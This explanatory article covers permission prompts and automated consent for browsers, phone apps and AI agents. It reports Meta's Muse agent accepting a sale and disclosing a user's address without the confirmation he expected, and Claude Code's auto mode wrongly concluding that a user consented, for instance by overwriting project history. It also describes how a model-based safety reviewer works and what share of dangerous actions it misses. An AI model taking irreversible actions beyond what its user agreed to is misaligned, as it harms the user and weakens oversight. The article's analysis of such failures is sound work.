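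The researchers also surveyed 13,109 people who had just received a quieted prompt, including some on the often-refused websites. About half had not noticed it. Although 84 percent found the quieting at least moderately helpful, 25 percent said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request. Only 40 percent chose a useful first step for allowing it. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's intentions differ from their behavior, but some may not have known they could still allow the request. Only 1.3 percent of the people invited agreed to take the survey, so these percentages may not hold for Chrome users in general.

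Chrome already uses two of the remedies for preference drift. If a user has seen fewer than four ordinary prompts in 28 days, Chrome turns the model off and shows ordinary prompts again. It also overrides the model often enough that at least 15 to 30 percent of a user's prompts stay ordinary, even if the model would quiet all of them. Someone who once refused everything therefore gets regular chances to answer differently.

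The model's inputs don't identify the website making the request. Google found in a small sample that people who often deny requests elsewhere are more likely to grant them to popular productivity, news and social media sites. The list of often-refused websites accounts for the site but treats all users alike.

Google's published results for the model are from 2023, and the model may work differently in 2026. Separately, Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* announced that the browser would remove notification permission from sites the user hasn't interacted with recently. This is a kind of expiry for standing permissions, based on use instead of time.

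### Recommended answers

A recommendation saves the user the work of forming an opinion about every request but leaves the decision to her. If she disagrees, she can reject the recommendation before any data is shared, and the system can learn from her answer.

In *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested a permission assistant on 72 people's own Android phones. It asked each user a few questions about the apps on their phone, assigned them to a profile and recommended settings, explaining each recommendation. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021), it made no recommendation when the profile's members disagreed too much or there was too little data.

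Participants accepted 78.7 percent of the recommendations. For the rest of the study, their phones sent them daily messages about what their apps were doing, for instance that an app had shared their location several times, to make them reconsider their settings. Participants changed only 5.1 percent of the settings they had adopted on the assistant's advice, so they accepted and kept about three quarters of the recommendations. *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016) reports that the 49 people with the assistant were also more comfortable with their settings than the 23 without it.

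The low reversal rate is better evidence that the advice was good than the acceptance rate is. People may accept advice because they trust the assistant or want to finish, and Groschupp and colleagues found that users often agreed with a model after reading its reasons. The daily messages later gave participants information to judge the advice by, but people also leave settings alone out of inertia. To separate good advice from deference, researchers could recommend some settings at random and compare how often people keep those with how often they keep the others.

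Sadeh, who worked on the study, told Carnegie Mellon's news service that the profiles had led to useful recommendations. According to the article, such an assistant may eventually be trustworthy enough to make many decisions automatically. The acceptance rate alone wouldn't justify that step, because users rejected about one recommendation in five, and an automatic system would have applied those too.

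### Standing rules and the Muse case

A system can also turn a prediction into a proposed rule. The user decides once, in advance, whether to accept a rule she can read, and it then gives the same result every time. She may think more carefully about a proposed rule than about a routine prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Some will have rejected a plan because they disagreed with the method, so the comparison doesn't show that they were thinking about permissions.

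The rules people write are often too broad. In June 2026, about half of active users of the Claude Code command line had written at least one rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many had allowed a whole scripting language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. Others had clicked "don't ask again" in a prompt.

A proposal based on the permission history could be narrower. Suppose the traveler has approved 20 requests from the booking tool to see when she is free. The system could propose a rule that covers only free and busy times, only for planning trips and only for 90 days. It could list the past requests that the rule would have allowed, including any she had denied, and let her edit the rule, which would take effect only once she accepted it.

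Her confirmation matters because a run of approvals is weak evidence that she would rarely deny such requests. If she would deny a fraction d of them, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1 − d)ⁿ. If she would deny 45 percent, there is still a 5 percent chance of five approvals in a row. The chance is also 5 percent for 20 approvals if she would deny 14 percent, and for about 60 if she would deny 5 percent. This assumes she considered each request separately.

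*Enabling Privacy-compliant and Context-aware Tool Use by Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Carbune, Wichers and Riva, 2025) proposes an agent that uses the user's behavior to learn when it may fetch her data from an app instead of asking her for it. The agent would gain access gradually as she showed more trust. The design has been published but not tested as a product.

Even a rule the user chose can cover more than she intended. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that in September 2026 the technology reviewer Matt Robb had Meta's agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him. Muse accepted a buyer's offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb later realized he had set a permission to "Always". He had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that Muse had not violated its privacy controls, and said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

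Both accounts can be true, because a system can follow the recorded permission exactly and still do something the user didn't expect. A better predictor alone would not have solved this, because if it treated "Always" as evidence of what Robb wanted, it would have predicted his approval with high confidence. The prompt could have listed what the permission covered, with separate choices for answering questions, agreeing on a price and sharing an address. The last two deserve their own confirmation because Robb could not easily withdraw from an agreed sale and could not take back his address once the buyer had it.

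### Decisions without a prompt

When a system decides and then reports, the user can check a day's decisions in a few minutes at a time that suits her. This works well if she can still reverse a mistake when she reads the report. In Robb's case, the report would have come after the buyer had the address. For actions that can't be reversed, the system could announce the action and wait before taking it, but if the user has to answer immediately, the announcement is another prompt. Reports also help only people who read them, and most participants in the 2018 phone study did not.

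One argument for silent decisions is that apps on a phone make thousands of requests a day, and nobody would read a report on all of them. Frequent prompts also seem to make people less careful. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Staying silent about harmless, reversible actions may therefore leave users more attention for the others.

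Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, works largely this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of review:

- reading and searching files, and anything covered by the user's narrower rules, goes ahead without further checks;
- edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them in version control;
- a language model reviews everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

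The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the model to approve an action. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. If the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. The system asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

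Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. The table below compares auto mode's error rates in different tests.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorized actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions of Anthropic employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
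| Generated attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| Tasks with deliberately unclear limits | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The first three rows are Anthropic's figures. The first test had only 52 actions, so the true rate of missed actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The last row comes from a stress test summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. That test placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. Some of the missed actions never reached the reviewing model, but even among the actions it should have caught at the level that model reviews, the system missed 70.3 percent.

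These results suggest that the model is much better at recognizing obviously dangerous commands than the limits of what the user agreed to. Anthropic also found that, in most of the cases auto mode had missed in employees' sessions, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

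Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how carefully that person would otherwise review commands. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. But the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their tasks may explain part of that gap. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backward for people who carefully check every action.

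GitHub's programming agent, Copilot, leaves more decisions to the user. The technology writer Eric Thomas reports that its assisted mode became generally available on October 26, 2026, in the command-line version, the Copilot app and the Visual Studio Code editor. When the agent wants to run a command, access a file path or open a web address, a language model evaluates the request. Actions that the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and all others wait for the user's approval. If Copilot wrongly blocks an action, the user therefore has to answer a prompt, whereas in Claude Code the agent usually has to make another attempt.

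### Predicting the user's answer or judging the risk

Like the predictors in the earlier sections, Claude Code and Copilot decide which requests to put to the user, but apparently not by predicting her answer from her permission history. By contrast, if two users gave an agent identical instructions and settings but had answered past requests differently, Chrome's model could treat their next requests differently.

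Auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, would treat the two users alike. Its main instructions are the same for everyone. Users can add trusted places, blocked actions and exceptions, and the model checks what they have authorized in the current session, but Anthropic doesn't describe it learning from their answers in past sessions. Thomas likewise describes Copilot's assisted mode as judging whether the request is safe, with no role for earlier answers. So both are better described as risk classifiers than as preference predictors.

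The difference affects how to read their error rates. Researchers usually test a preference predictor against the user's answers and a risk classifier against actions that someone has labeled dangerous or harmless. Since Claude Code users approve 97 percent of prompts, a preference predictor that always predicted "allow" would match 97 percent of their answers but let through every dangerous command. A risk classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from users' answers.

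On the other hand, a risk classifier can't identify harmless requests that a particular user dislikes. Sharing free and busy times with a booking tool is safe by most standards, but the traveler may not want anyone to see them. Under auto mode, she would have to say so in a message or write a rule, whereas a preference predictor could learn it from her denials.

Designers could combine a risk check with a preference predictor by running the risk check first and letting the predictor decide only on requests that pass. The user's approval history could then make the system stricter but never override a block. Giving that history to the risk classifier as evidence of consent would be riskier. According to Anthropic, a user's earlier approval of a similar action was one of the signals that misled auto mode.

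### Reasons, logs, undo and fixed limits

The more a system does without asking, the more its users need ways to understand and correct its decisions. In the Chrome survey, 46 percent of respondents didn't know why the browser had blocked the request, and only 22 percent gave an accurate reason. Respondents who felt uneasy most often said they wanted more control.

The wording of the explanation may also affect how people feel. When Chrome quieted a notification request with the explanation "based on your past choices", 30 percent of people felt at least moderately uneasy, compared with 18 percent when the explanation was that most people block the site or that its notifications may be disruptive. The two groups also visited different websites and saw different icons, so the wording may not be the cause.

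When the system recommends an answer, it should explain why by citing evidence, such as "you denied this tool twice in May", without arguing for the answer. When it decides automatically, it should identify the earlier answer or rule it applied, so that the user can correct it. A standing rule needs a plain list of what it covers, which Robb apparently didn't have when he chose "Always".

A log becomes important once the system acts without a prompt. Meta says Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions. Few people read logs routinely, so a log is mainly useful for finding out what happened after something goes wrong. Each entry should therefore include the request, the recipient and whether the user, a rule or the predictor made the decision. The system can report unusual or hard-to-reverse decisions to the user separately and leave the rest in the log.

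The role a prediction should have depends on whether the user can undo a mistake. A quieter prompt only needs to give the user an obvious way to allow the request after all, though Chrome's survey suggests that even this is hard to provide. The system can reasonably decide silently on an edit that version control can reverse, but it should at most recommend an answer about sharing a passport scan, which can't be undone. This follows from the same rule that sets the threshold for asking, since a mistake does less harm if the user can reverse it.

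Some limits should stay fixed no matter how often the user has approved similar requests. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave the mode or run the command herself. Auto mode also ignores rules broad enough to allow any command. In Copilot, companies can prohibit the "Allow All" setting and still permit assisted mode.

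However, a fixed rule is only as reliable as the method that detects violations. Auto mode relies on a language model to recognize actions that would leak data, and in the March tests, the model missed 5.7 percent of the generated attempts. A sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the network or other files, can block an action without interpreting it. But users have to configure it for each new capability, and an agent that books flights can't work without the network.
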